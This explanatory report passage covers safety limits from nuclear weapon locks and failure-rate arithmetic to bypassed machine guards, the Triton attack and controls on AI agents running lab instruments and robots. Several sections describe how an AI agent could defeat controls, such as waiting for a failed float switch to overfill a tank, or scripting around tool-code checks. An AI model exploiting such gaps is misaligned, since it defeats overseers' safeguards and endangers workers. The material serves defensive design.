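A PAL is mainly useful before the president authorises the use of nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks describes it as protection mainly for weapons in storage and transit, and argues that the danger of unauthorised use grows after a first limited strike. By then commanders need flexibility, and some of the codes may already have been released. A PAL no longer restrains a crew once they have unlocked the weapon.

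Permissive action links (PALs) also leave much of the work of controlling nuclear weapons to people. The State Department's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) defines PALs as "supplements to the administrative controls" over the weapons. Some states have relied on administrative controls alone. The United States offered PAL technology to the Soviet Union in 1971, but the Soviets preferred, in a phrase Bellovin quotes, "people watching people who watched still other people".

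A Pakistani general once told Agnew that Pakistan controlled its warheads by storing them apart from their missiles. Agnew disliked this because someone could drive off with a warhead in a pickup truck. A permissive action link (PAL) would not prevent the theft, but the stolen warhead would be locked. Agnew wanted to share the technology with India and Pakistan, but an American official told him that the government's lawyers thought the Nonproliferation Treaty forbade it.

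Even a perfect PAL checks only the code. Several nuclear-armed countries give one political leader the sole legal authority to order a nuclear attack. If that leader gives the order in a panic or because of a false warning, the code is still genuine and the weapon unlocks. Similarly, a device for approving payments cannot stop its rightful owner from approving a foolish one. Stopping a bad order requires a second person who is entitled to refuse it and who holds something the weapon cannot work without.

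## Calculating how much protection limits give

A second lock, sensor or person adds protection only if it still works when the first has failed. Engineers can use simple arithmetic to estimate how much it adds.

Suppose a control program runs a pump to fill a tank with solvent. Two limits outside the program guard against an overflow. A float switch near the top cuts the pump's power when the liquid reaches it. A pressure gauge at the bottom closes a valve in the supply pipe when the liquid gets too heavy. Engineers call each occasion when a limit has to act a "demand". Here, a demand occurs whenever the program keeps pumping into a full tank. In this example, each limit fails on one demand in 1,000.

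### Failures with a shared cause

If the two limits fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same demand is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, as with a warhead's two stronglinks.

In practice, the same residue may clog both devices, or the same technician may set both wrongly. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) describes a widely used way to allow for this, the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed share of each device's failures, β, has causes that also disable the other. If each device fails with probability *p*, the chance of both failing is about β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

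With β at 5 per cent, the first term is 5 in 100,000 and the second is just under one in a million. The pair is therefore about fifty times as likely to fail as the simple multiplication would indicate.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both limits fail on a demand |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 5% | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 12% | about 1 in 8,300 |
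| 20% | about 1 in 5,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

The shared failures make up nearly all of the total, so if 5 per cent of failures are shared, adding a third limit with the same weakness would only lower the risk from 5.1 to 5.0 in 100,000. Halving the shared failures would nearly halve the risk.

The right value for β is uncertain. According to exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, IEC 61508 gives a range of 1 to 10 per cent for field equipment, such as sensors and valves. Hauge and colleagues reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and estimated 11 to 20 per cent, depending on the equipment, whereas the industry's handbook had used 5 to 7 per cent. Results varied widely between installations, and some had no shared failures in certain groups of equipment.

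The same problem affects methods of training AI models to be safe. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten methods that each fail one time in ten. If the methods fail independently, all ten fail together once in 10 billion times, but if their failures coincide perfectly, all ten fail together one time in ten. Dung and Mai compared seven real methods and tentatively concluded that the methods share many weaknesses. A float switch probably shares few of these weaknesses, because it works the same way however the model was trained.

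### Why two modest limits are easier to prove than one superb one

A designer could try to build a single limit that fails once in a million demands. The trouble is showing that it does.

A device that fails each trial with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing *n* trials. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, that chance drops to 5 per cent after about 3,000 trials. An engineer who sees 3,000 trials without a failure can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the general rule as 3/*p* trials without a failure for 95 per cent confidence and 4.6/*p* for 99 per cent. If one trial fails, the engineer needs about 4,700 trials in total, instead of 3,000, for 95 per cent confidence.

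By this rule, supporting a claim of one in a million takes about 3 million trials, while testing the tank's two limits separately takes about 6,000. Wolfgang adds that a single safety system that met the Walske criteria on its own would be much harder and more expensive to build. The Therac-25 fault tree gave a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ for choosing the wrong mode. If that meant the chance per treatment, demonstrating it would have taken about 750 million treatments without a failure.

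Even 3,000 trials can be too many to run. *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) notes that about 700 failure-free tests would give only 50 per cent confidence in one subsystem, and only under one set of conditions. Sandia therefore "asserts" a weapon's safety based on physics, limited testing, quality control and expert judgement.

The 6,000 trials on the tank also don't test the most important assumption, that the limits fail independently, because each limit was tested alone. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, show how misleading this can be. If each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably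 not reveal it.

The assumption that failures are independent has done poorly for software when failures are common enough to count. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli think the assumption is reasonable for hardware that wears out, provided the parts have separate power supplies and sit in separate, shielded cases, but not for design mistakes.

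Engineers therefore have to use the design to argue that the parts are independent. Brewer lists ways to encourage independence, including different materials, different physical principles, different design teams and distance between the parts. The float and the gauge are fairly independent because one responds to the liquid's level and the other to its weight, but they would be less so if they shared a power supply.

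### Hidden faults and regular testing

A float switch may sit unused for years, and if it sticks, nobody knows until the tank overfills or someone tests it. Its chance of failing on demand therefore depends on how often it is tested.

Let λ be the rate at which the switch develops hidden dangerous faults and τ the time between tests. A fault is equally likely to start at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval. The average probability of failure on demand is then about λτ/2. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, use an example rate of 2 faults per million hours:

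- With yearly tests (8,760 hours), the probability is 0.0088, or about 1 in 114.
- With monthly tests (730 hours), it is 0.00073, or about 1 in 1,370.

Someone has to test this switch every 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks, to reach the 1 in 1,000 assumed for the tank. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a switch like this would go about 56 years before its first hidden fault, so most of those tests will find nothing, and a manager may easily conclude that they are a waste of time.

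The formula covers a whole limit only if λ includes every part of it. A float switch needs a sensor, wiring and a contactor to cut the power, and a fault in any of them defeats it. If three parts each fail once in 1,000 demands, the limit fails about three times in 1,000.

Testing both limits on the same day also raises the chance that both are broken at once, because each is most likely to be broken just before its next test. The average probability that both are broken becomes (λτ)²/3 instead of (λτ/2)², which raises one in a million to about 1.3 in a million. Alternating the tests brings the average below one in a million and makes a tired technician less likely to leave both limits switched off on the same day.

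Repairs can add far more to the failure probability than hidden faults do. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a pair of devices, tested yearly, that each develop one hidden fault per million hours. Hidden faults alone give the pair a failure probability of about 1 in 39,000. If the plant keeps running with both devices disconnected during each month-long repair, the repairs add about 1 in 700. Stopping the pump during repairs would remove that contribution.

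### The bands in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 for the highest risks. Intertek (2026) describes two scales, one for limits that rarely have to act and one for limits that act often or all the time.

| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
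| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The float switch falls in the SIL 2 band with yearly testing and the SIL 3 band with monthly testing. These bands apply if the switch is needed less than about once a year. If the program constantly tried to overfill the tank, any fault in the switch would cause an overflow long before the next test, so the band would depend only on the fault rate. At 2 faults per million hours, the switch would be in the SIL 1 band.

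To qualify for its level, a device must meet the standard's requirements for design, operation and maintenance as well as the figure. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that the standard treats software oddly. It assigns software a level that implies a failure rate, but it recommends development methods and doesn't require anyone to show that the software achieves that rate. They know of very few cases where anyone has shown this adequately.

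The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* gives early 2027 as the release date for the standard's third edition. Voting on the first part closed on 13 November 2026. The IEC, which publishes the standard, lists new requirements on common-cause failures among the changes to the second part.

### When an agent makes thousands of demands

Suppose the old control program left the pump running too long about once a year. With only the float switch to stop the pump, the tank would overflow about once in 1,000 years. The owner then hands control of the pump to an AI agent that makes the same mistake every day.

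The switch breaks about once in 57 years, and an overflow now follows soon after. That is much more often than once in 1,000 years, but even a hundred mistakes a day would not raise the rate much further unless the extra use wore out the switch.

A limit that checks each command separately has no such floor. For example, if a program scans the agent's commands to block dangerous ones, and misses each dangerous command with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* dangerous commands gets through is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

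| Dangerous commands | One check, missing 1 in 1,000 | Two checks, 5% of misses shared | Two independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 40% | 1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 99% | 10% |

Sandia's engineers faced the same difficulty with stronglinks that can be reset. Mueller and colleagues explain that the engineers divided the acceptable risk by the largest credible number of tries to get the risk they could allow per try. Anyone limiting an agent can do the same or cap the number of tries, as some permissive action links do.

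More use also exposes rarer failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a one-in-a-hundred-million prompt that makes a chat model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts would probably miss it, but ten billion uses would include about a hundred such prompts.

One possible method, from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), is to measure how close a model comes to failing in tests and extrapolate to the worst case in use. Schwarzer and Niekum tried it on toxic prompts from real users, measuring the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They could make such forecasts considerably more accurate by retraining the models, but a forecast still can't cover a kind of input that was absent from both the tests and the training.

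### When someone looks for the failing case

All these calculations treat failures as chance events. Ladkin and Littlewood stress that a test record supports a failure rate only if future inputs have exactly the same distribution as past ones. They describe software in which a special combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode that stops it from doing its safety job. The software may have thousands of successes in its operating history without ever having received that combination. An insider who knows the combination can make the software fail almost every time.

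The same device can have a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for ordinary users and close to 100 per cent for one particular person. A test with ordinary inputs measures only the first rate.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) contrasts error-detecting codes, which catch accidental noise in data transmission, with cryptographic authentication, which guards against forgery. A 32-bit checksum misses random corruption about once in 4 billion times, but a forger can change the message and compute a new checksum, so the altered message passes the check every time. A code that depends on a secret key prevents this for as long as the key stays secret.

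Multiplying the probabilities of independent failures also doesn't work when someone causes the failures deliberately. Langner (2017) observes that safety analysts used to leave out simultaneous failures of several components because they were so unlikely, whereas an attacker would logically cause several at once. Someone who wants the tank to overflow will jam the float and disconnect the gauge, so the one-in-a-million figure doesn't apply.

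Even when faults are random, an opponent who can see them can exploit them. Suppose an agent runs 500 tanks, each protected from overflow only by a float switch, and can read every switch's condition. If each switch averages 2 faults per million hours, one of the 500 will fail about every 1,000 hours. An agent that wanted to cause an overflow would only have to wait about six weeks and then overfill the tank with the failed switch.

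In a discussion of IEC 61508, Bishop (2015), of the consultancy Adelard, argued that the likelihood of deliberate events, such as attacks, varies and is hard to quantify, while that of random events is fairly constant. According to IEC, the standard's new edition requires analysts to consider security when they identify hazards, but otherwise sets no requirements for dealing with malicious action and refers readers to separate security standards.

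### Bounding the harm instead

A designer may be able to calculate how bad an overflow could get without knowing how likely it is. Suppose the tank holds 5,000 litres, the pump draws from a supply vessel that holds 4,000, and a wall around both forms a basin that holds 10,000. Whatever commands the agent sends, at most 9,000 litres can spill, and the basin can hold all of it. The designer can work this out without estimating the agent's error rate, intentions or skill.

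If the supply is a pipeline, the bound on a spill is the maximum flow rate multiplied by the response time. A pump that cannot move more than 100 litres a minute spills at most 6,000 litres in an hour. That bound holds only if someone reliably checks the pump every hour and can shut it off by hand. The bound for a supply vessel similarly depends on controlling refills, since refilling it gives the agent another 4,000 litres to spill.

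Failure rates then become useful again for the parts that the agent can neither reach nor observe. For example, an engineer can estimate how often walls of a given type crack. But if the basin has a drain with a motorised valve on the agent's network, the agent can open the drain, and the basin's 10,000-litre capacity is no longer a limit.

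## Preventing people and attackers from disabling a limit

A calculated failure rate applies only while the limit is in place. People often disable working limits, usually because the limit slows a job and occasionally because they want to do harm.

### How often workers bypass guards

German accident insurers kept hearing of serious injuries on machines with bypassed guards, but their statistics did not record bypassing as a cause. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke et al., 2006) used two surveys to find out how common bypassing was and why people did it.

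The first survey collected 940 questionnaires, about two-thirds of them from inspectors and company safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that almost 37 per cent of the safeguards on metalworking machines were bypassed, 14 per cent permanently and 23 per cent temporarily (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006, *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*). These figures are estimates by experienced people rather than counts of bypassed safeguards.

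For the second survey, inspectors examined 202 actual cases during factory visits. According to the full German report, available from DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, a bypass took about 12 minutes on average, and in about three-quarters of cases nobody had to make or buy a special tool. Most of the machines were fairly modern, with 58 per cent dating from 1995 or later.

Workers bypassed guards mainly to save time. In the first survey, 43 per cent of the reasons given concerned faster work, pressure to perform or higher output. Operators in the second survey also wanted a better view of the work, and about 9 per cent said the job required the bypass. This was sometimes true, since 30 to 40 per cent of the machines bypassed for set-up or automatic running offered no safe way to do the work with the guard active.

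In 69 per cent of cases, a bypass made for one task was still in place when the machine went back to automatic running, although respondents thought 90 per cent of bypasses were quick to undo.

Inspectors rated the danger from these bypasses at 4.2 on a six-point scale, while operators rated it at 2.5. Experience can lead an operator to underestimate the danger. Suppose reaching past a bypassed guard has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an injury, and an operator does it 250 times a year. On average, 40 years would pass before the first injury, so almost everything the operator sees suggests the guard is unnecessary. A company with 400 such operators would have about ten injuries a year.

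DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a newer survey of 839 people, mostly safety professionals, from 2020 to 2022. They estimated that 27.2 per cent of machines had bypassed safeguards, 10 per cent permanently. This isn't directly comparable with the older figure of 37 per cent, which counted safeguards in metalworking, while the newer one counts machines in all industries. For woodworking and metalworking alone, the newer estimate is 39.6 per cent of machines. The two surveys still can't show whether metalworkers now bypass safeguards more or less, because the newer one counts a machine with several safeguards even if only one is bypassed.

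Respondents most often linked bypassing to troubleshooting, followed by set-up and repair. Half said a superior had known about a bypass in their company. Of these respondents, 36.8 per cent reported an accident caused by bypassing, compared with 17.9 per cent of those whose superiors had not known. Tolerant managers probably make bypassing more common, but a respondent who knows about a company's bypasses is also more likely to know about its accidents. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reports an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany from bypassed safeguards.

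### Reducing the motive as well as the means

ISO 14119 is the international standard for interlocks on machine guards. The final draft of its current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), defines "defeat" as making an interlock ineffective by hand or with readily available objects, in a way the designer could reasonably foresee. Such objects include coins, adhesive tape, string, screwdrivers and untracked spare keys. The standard is therefore aimed at workers in a hurry, and a device that meets it may not stop a well-equipped saboteur.

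Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a page by a maker of interlocks, explains the procedure in the previous edition:

1. Install the interlock according to the standard's basic rules.
2. Ask whether anyone is likely to have a motive to defeat it.
3. If so, try to remove the motive by changing the design or adding a special mode for work such as tool changes and fault-finding.
4. If a motive remains, make the interlock harder to defeat.

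A lathe operator may open the door during set-up because the window is too small to see the cutting tool. The designer could hide the door's interlock switch or fit a coded one, which works only with a matching part on the door. Under the standard, the coding is high-level if there are more than 1,000 variants. But the operator still can't see the tool and will look for another way around the interlock. A larger window removes the reason to open the door. A set-up mode that turns the lathe slowly, and only while the operator holds down a button, makes it safer to work with the door open.

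The clause on defeating interlocks in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2013) was titled "Design to minimize defeat possibilities of interlocking devices". Fortress Safety complained that work on the new edition still concentrated on obstacles to defeat, which it said only move the problem elsewhere. The clause is now titled "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat", but it still includes additional measures against defeat. BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2026) reproduces the current text with a European amendment from June.

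The surveys fit the idea that motive matters. In the newer survey, 45 per cent of respondents said workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as interlocked doors, but only 15 per cent said this of devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less. Light barriers may also be harder to defeat than door switches, so the difference doesn't prove that motive matters.

DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for manufacturers, also describes how to detect a bypassed guard switch. The machine's control system can compare each switch's signal with the stage of work. For example, if an operator has to open a door to remove each finished part and the switch has signalled "closed" for the last 20 parts, someone has probably bypassed it.

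The guide also tells manufacturers not to supply spare parts that make bypassing easy, and not to let their own service staff bypass guards. This advice is needed because in 10 of the 202 cases in the 2006 study, the manufacturer had supplied the means of bypassing, such as a code or key, and in 19 its service staff had shown the customer how to bypass the guard.

### Overrides that outlast the maintenance

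Some work does require a limit to be off for a while. The danger is that it stays off. Take the solvent tank's float switch, with 2 hidden faults per million hours and monthly tests, and suppose that technicians override it for two hours each month to clean the tank while the pump stays in service. If a demand is equally likely at any time, the switch will fail to act with the following probabilities:

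| What happens during the year | Chance that the switch fails to act |
|---|---|
| No overrides | about 1 in 1,370 |
| Technicians remove every override after two hours | about 1 in 290 |
| They forget one override until the next cleaning, a month later | about 1 in 12 |
| They forget one, but it expires after eight hours | about 1 in 240 |

A single memory lapse does far more damage than the hidden faults, and a timer nearly eliminates that damage. The risk during maintenance may be higher than the table shows, because people are working close to the equipment and running it in unusual ways.

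When an override expires, the limit should take effect again, which at worst stops the pump in the middle of a job. A warning a few minutes before expiry gives technicians time to renew the override deliberately. Renewal should take some effort, though, because an override that needs only one keystroke can become routine, as pressing "P" did on the Therac-25.

### The Triton attack

A worker has to be at the machine to bypass a guard switch, but someone in another country can disable a programmable safety controller's protection.

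In 2017, intruders installed malware, now known as Triton, on safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. SecurityWeek reported that the security company CyberX thought the target was probably in Saudi Arabia. The controllers, Schneider Electric's Triconex model, were designed to shut the plant down safely in an emergency. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute.

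Two features of the installation mattered most. The safety system was on a network that the intruders could reach through the plant's office and control systems. The controllers also had a physical key switch that was supposed to allow reprogramming only in the "PROGRAM" position. According to a US government advisory in GCVE's vulnerability database, the malware worked only with the switch in that position. Someone had evidently left it there, much as the German machine operators left their bypasses in place after finishing the task.

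A key switch is a good safeguard only if turning it back restores the protection. According to a US report quoted by Chemical Facility Security News (2018), the Triton malware kept its access whatever the position of the key, so the switch can't have physically cut off every way of changing the controller. A switch that disconnects the circuit needed for writing to memory would be a much stronger limit than one whose position the controller's software reads and acts on.

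The FBI explains that bugs in the malware caused an anomaly, which several controllers detected, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. Investigators found the malware while looking into the shutdown. The fail-safe design worked, but without those bugs, the plant might have kept running with a safety system that the intruders controlled.

A compromised safety system does no harm by itself, but it is dangerous if other malware disturbs the process at the same time, according to a US analysis cited by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017). An operator may not notice the compromise until the plant needs an emergency shutdown. An attacker who can reach both the safety system and the process controls can disable the shutdown and then create the emergency, so a network that connects the two can be a common cause of failure.

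### Separating the safety system

The Canadian alert and the FBI notice both pass on advice based on the manufacturer's. They recommend the following:

- Put safety controllers on an isolated network, and never connect the computers that program them to any other network.
- Lock the controllers in cabinets, and don't leave them in "PROGRAM".
- Show an alarm on operators' screens whenever the key is in that position.
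- Scan discs and USB drives before using them on the safety network.

The FBI also recommends auditing the physical keys regularly and using a unidirectional gateway if other systems need data from the safety system. The gateway lets data out but provides no path back in, so managers can see readings at their desks and nobody can send the safety system a command from there.

Isolation makes updates slower. Schneider Electric fixed the vulnerability in a version released in June 2018, yet the FBI warned in March 2022 that plants were still using older versions. A remote update would have reached those controllers sooner, but it would have required a connection that isolation is meant to remove. If a device rarely needs new features, it is usually better to carry a checked update to it by hand, provided that someone is responsible for doing it.

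### Checks for a reviewer

These cases suggest five questions that a reviewer can ask about any limit, from a door switch to a safety controller.

| Question | Good answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the limit? | A few named people who gain nothing from weakening it | The people or software it restrains |
| Does a change require someone to be there? | Yes, with a key that they take away afterwards | The key stays in the switch |
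| Is a bypass visible, and does it expire? | It sets off an alarm and ends on a timer | A wire behind a panel |
| Do updates arrive remotely? | No, someone brings a checked copy to the device | They come over the control system's network |
| When did someone last test it by demanding that it act? | On a recorded date, and the machine stopped | Nobody knows, but the status light is green |

The first question applies to a production manager whose bonus depends on output and to an AI agent that maintains its own limits. The formal list of authorised people may not fully answer it, because anyone on a shift can make changes if the whole shift knows the password, just as the eight zeros apparently let any Minuteman crew enable its missiles.

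Reviewers should inspect the equipment as well as the paperwork. A company's written policy may forbid bypassing even though its supervisors know about several bypasses. Troubleshooting and set-up are good times to visit because workers most often defeat guards for these tasks.

To answer the last question, a technician has to safely create the condition that should trigger the limit and watch the final effect. With the tank, this means raising the float and checking that the pump stops. Reading the switch's status on a screen doesn't test the contactor that cuts the power, and after an attack the displayed status may be false.

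A controller can pass a test even if someone has altered its program, because the altered program could behave normally until a chosen moment. For programmable devices, the reviewer therefore also needs a way to compare the installed program with a trusted copy, using equipment that doesn't rely on the controller's own report. A mechanical float switch has no program to check, which is a good reason to prefer one where it would work.

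### When the limit is wrong

A serious objection to making limits so hard to change is that some of them are wrong. At Warsaw, the A320's pilots could not override the logic that kept the thrust reversers shut after the right-hand wheels had touched down. Some of the German machines were impossible to set up without bypassing a guard. If nobody can change a bad limit, people may get hurt, or they may find a cruder way around it.

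The checks allow a limit to be changed, but they require that the person or program under restraint cannot change it alone, and that others can see when someone changes it. Anyone should be able to stop a machine, but weakening its protection should require a second person who is physically present. ISO 14119, for example, includes escape and emergency releases for locked guards, so that a worker trapped in a robot's enclosure can get out without finding a supervisor. The same release can cut the robot's power.

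This works less well when neither state is safe. A cockpit override might have helped at Warsaw, but it would also have created another way for a thrust reverser to open in flight, as one did on the Lauda Air 767. Designers have to compare the two dangers case by case and may still choose wrongly.

On most factory machines, designers have time to correct a bad limit if they hear about it. DGUV's guide asks manufacturers to have service staff report any bypasses they find, so that designers can learn why workers wanted them. Almost half the respondents in the newer survey also wanted managers to take tougher action against bypassing. Tougher action makes sense when workers have a safe way to do the job. Otherwise, it will probably just teach them to remove the bypass before an inspector arrives, and the designer will never learn that the guard was a problem.

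## Limiting an AI agent's use of machines

AI agents now run laboratory instruments and, in a few places, take measurements on particle accelerators. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the AI company Anthropic had previewed the Model Hardware Standard, a common format for connecting AI models to equipment. The company said the standard cuts the time to connect a device from weeks or months to hours or minutes. Each device gets a driver, a program that translates simple commands such as "read" and "write" for the hardware. According to Anthropic, users describe the device in ordinary language, or let an agent interview them about it, and the driver then produces a file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and what safety limits apply. Telling an agent about a limit makes mistakes less likely, but the protection depends on whether the description is correct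 and whether something enforces the limit.

Early users report real gains. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran one type of drug-testing experiment about three times faster. At the quantum computing company QuEra, an agent developed a controller that returns a laser to its exact frequency 99.3 per cent of the time without human help. That is about one failure in 143 attempts, which is acceptable for a laser that a person can reset but not for a machine that injures someone each time it fails. Researchers at the drug company Genentech had to tell Anthropic's model that foam in a sample was causing errors, which the model had not identified as physical failures. An agent that treats a physical fault as a software bug may keep retrying, much as the Therac-25's operators kept pressing "P".

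Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed the evidence up to the end of August. They concluded that robots and automated laboratories demonstrate that AI control is feasible in bounded settings, but do not demonstrate that it is reliable when nobody is watching. They accept a company's preview as evidence that a system exists and of how it works, but not as independent evidence of its performance.

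Government agencies are more cautious than the early users. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, and eight partner agencies in seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) as voluntary guidance on the computers that control physical equipment, such as dams and water treatment plants. The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. They note that companies typically use such models in their business networks, on data exported from the plant, and recommend pushing that data out without giving the AI system a permanent connection back in.

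Where an AI system controls equipment, CISA and its partners want a person involved, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They also want the plant to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control. In the same guidance, they warn that staff who rely on AI may lose their manual skills. Manual control is therefore a useful fallback only if staff keep practising it.

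### A laboratory that treats its agents as fallible operators

*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI agents already working at the Advanced Photon Source (APS), a facility at Argonne National Laboratory that produces intense X-rays for experiments, and recommends ways to limit them. It recommends that engineers treat an agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller". A model may misread a written instruction never to move a motor too far, so every request should pass through controls that work the same way however the model behaves.

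At one station, a user showed an agent overview images of a sample and asked for a fine scan around the centre of a boundary. The agent found the boundary, fitted a line to it, calculated its centre at about *x* = 1,000 and *y* = −2,624, and sent a single scan command. The staff had bundled the steps of a scan into one tool, so the agent chose the numbers but could not put the steps in the wrong order.

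Suppose the agent adds a zero and requests *x* = 10,000 on a stage that may travel only to 5,000. Six kinds of control could apply to this request. In the table, a "channel" is a named value in the laboratory's control system, such as a motor's target position.

| Control | What it checks | Would it stop the request? | Status at the APS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's approval | Whether a person agrees to a consequential action | Only if the person notices the extra zero | Recommended |
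| Tool code | Whether the numbers are in range | Yes, if the request comes through the tool | Recommended where deeper layers lack the limit |
| Agent gateway | Which channels the agent may write to | Not if the agent may move this motor | Recommended |
| Queue lock | Whether another operation is running | Only during another operation | Running at some stations |
| Control system or motor firmware | Travel, speed and acceleration | Yes | Recommended as the best place for such limits |
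| Machine protection | Dangerous states of the equipment | Only if the movement creates one | Already exists; stays in charge |

An agent can bypass a check in its tool code by writing its own script and sending the command straight to the control system. Du and colleagues therefore recommend a separate gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. The gateway would let the agent read a named set of channels and write only to those its task requires. Changing the agent's code would not bypass the gateway, as long as the agent's computer had no other route to the equipment.

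Du and colleagues call the gateway the most robust place to separate reading from writing. As they describe it, though, the gateway filters by channel and doesn't check values. The agent needs to write to the motor's channel to do its job, so the gateway would let through both 1,000 and 10,000. The range check has to be closer to the motor. A switch at the end of the track that cuts the motor's current would work no matter how the wrong number reached the motor.

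They also recommend that a request outside the permitted range "fail closed", meaning that nothing moves. If the controller instead trimmed a request for 10,000 to the nearest permitted value, 5,000, the stage would move to a position nobody had asked for. Trimming is usually harmless for a speed, but trimming a position may put the sample in front of the wrong instrument.

The queue lock already works at stations that use a program called BAIT MCP to pass on agents' requests. The program sends read requests as background tasks, so an agent can check a motor's position during a scan, but it sends requests to change something to the single slot that runs the scans. While a scan occupies that slot, the queue blocks the change, whatever the agent intended.

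Like a railway lever frame, the queue lock controls only the commands that pass through it. It cannot detect a scientist moving a motor by hand or a second program writing directly to the control system. BAIT MCP also carries out permitted commands without waiting for human approval, because its designers left that step to the program that runs the agent. If that program doesn't require approval, the hardware will move without review. Du and colleagues state this openly, but it is easy to make mistakes when each program relies on the other for a safeguard.

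Agents also work on the accelerator that supplies every station. It has a single control system with a few million channels and no natural boundaries between its parts. An error could affect all the experiments at once, so the staff have made most of the agents' work on it read-only. In one investigation, an agent searched electrical measurements for the source of a 60-hertz wobble in the beam and found a power supply that is now due for inspection. Where the staff allow an agent to change a setting, the software checks the change against a list of permitted channels and the permitted range for each. For now, agents can make changes only within well-defined measurement procedures that engineers have tested.

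### Limiting a robot's force and speed

A robot arm can work in the same space as people, so the limits on its strength and speed matter more than those on an enclosed instrument. The energy of a moving arm is half its mass times the square of its speed. A 20-kilogram moving part carries 10 joules at 1 metre per second but only about 0.6 joules at a quarter of that speed. If the motors cannot drive the arm above the lower speed, its energy stays within that limit whatever command an agent sends.

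The safe force limit also depends on what the robot is holding. A push of 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5-kilogram bag, is harmless when spread over a padded surface of 10 square centimetres. The same push through a 1-square-millimetre point produces a thousand times the pressure. An agent that picks up a screwdriver can therefore make an otherwise safe robot dangerous without exceeding its force limit.

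ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. According to the machine safety company IBF Solutions, its 2025 edition sets pressure limits, which matter most for sharp edges, and force limits, which usually apply to broad contact. The standard also distinguishes between a robot pushing someone who can move away and one trapping a hand against a surface.

The 2025 edition also divides robots into Class I, which have less force and speed, and Class II, which must meet stricter requirements. IDEC, a maker of safety equipment, says most industrial robots are in Class II. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the edition adds a test for a Class I robot's maximum force, clearer rules on safety-related controls, and cybersecurity requirements where they affect safety.

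ISO (2025) lists mechanical, electromechanical and software-based ways to limit how far a robot can move. The mechanical limits are the hardest for software to undo. Although the standard was written before agents began operating robots, it can still be useful here because its requirements apply whether a command comes from a person, a fixed program or a model.

### Stop buttons and stopping distances

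An emergency stop usually has its own wiring. Pressing the button opens the circuit that keeps the motors powered, so the stop does not depend on the agent or the robot's ordinary program. A protective stop works similarly when a sensor detects a person. ISO also lists an interlock against unintended restarts. Without one, an agent that responds to every stoppage by sending "start" again could set a robot moving while a technician is still inside its enclosure.

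The stop button's main weakness is that someone has to be nearby and realise that they should press it. If a robot arm moves at 1 metre per second and its operator takes a second to react, the arm travels a metre before it begins to stop. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research group on the safety of robots controlled by AI, point out that stopping a large fleet may mean visiting many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A remote stop command would be faster, but it needs a permanent network connection to every robot, which attackers could also use.

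For automatic stops, engineers can calculate how far away a sensor must detect a person. ISO 13855, the standard on positioning such sensors, has long used this formula:

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*

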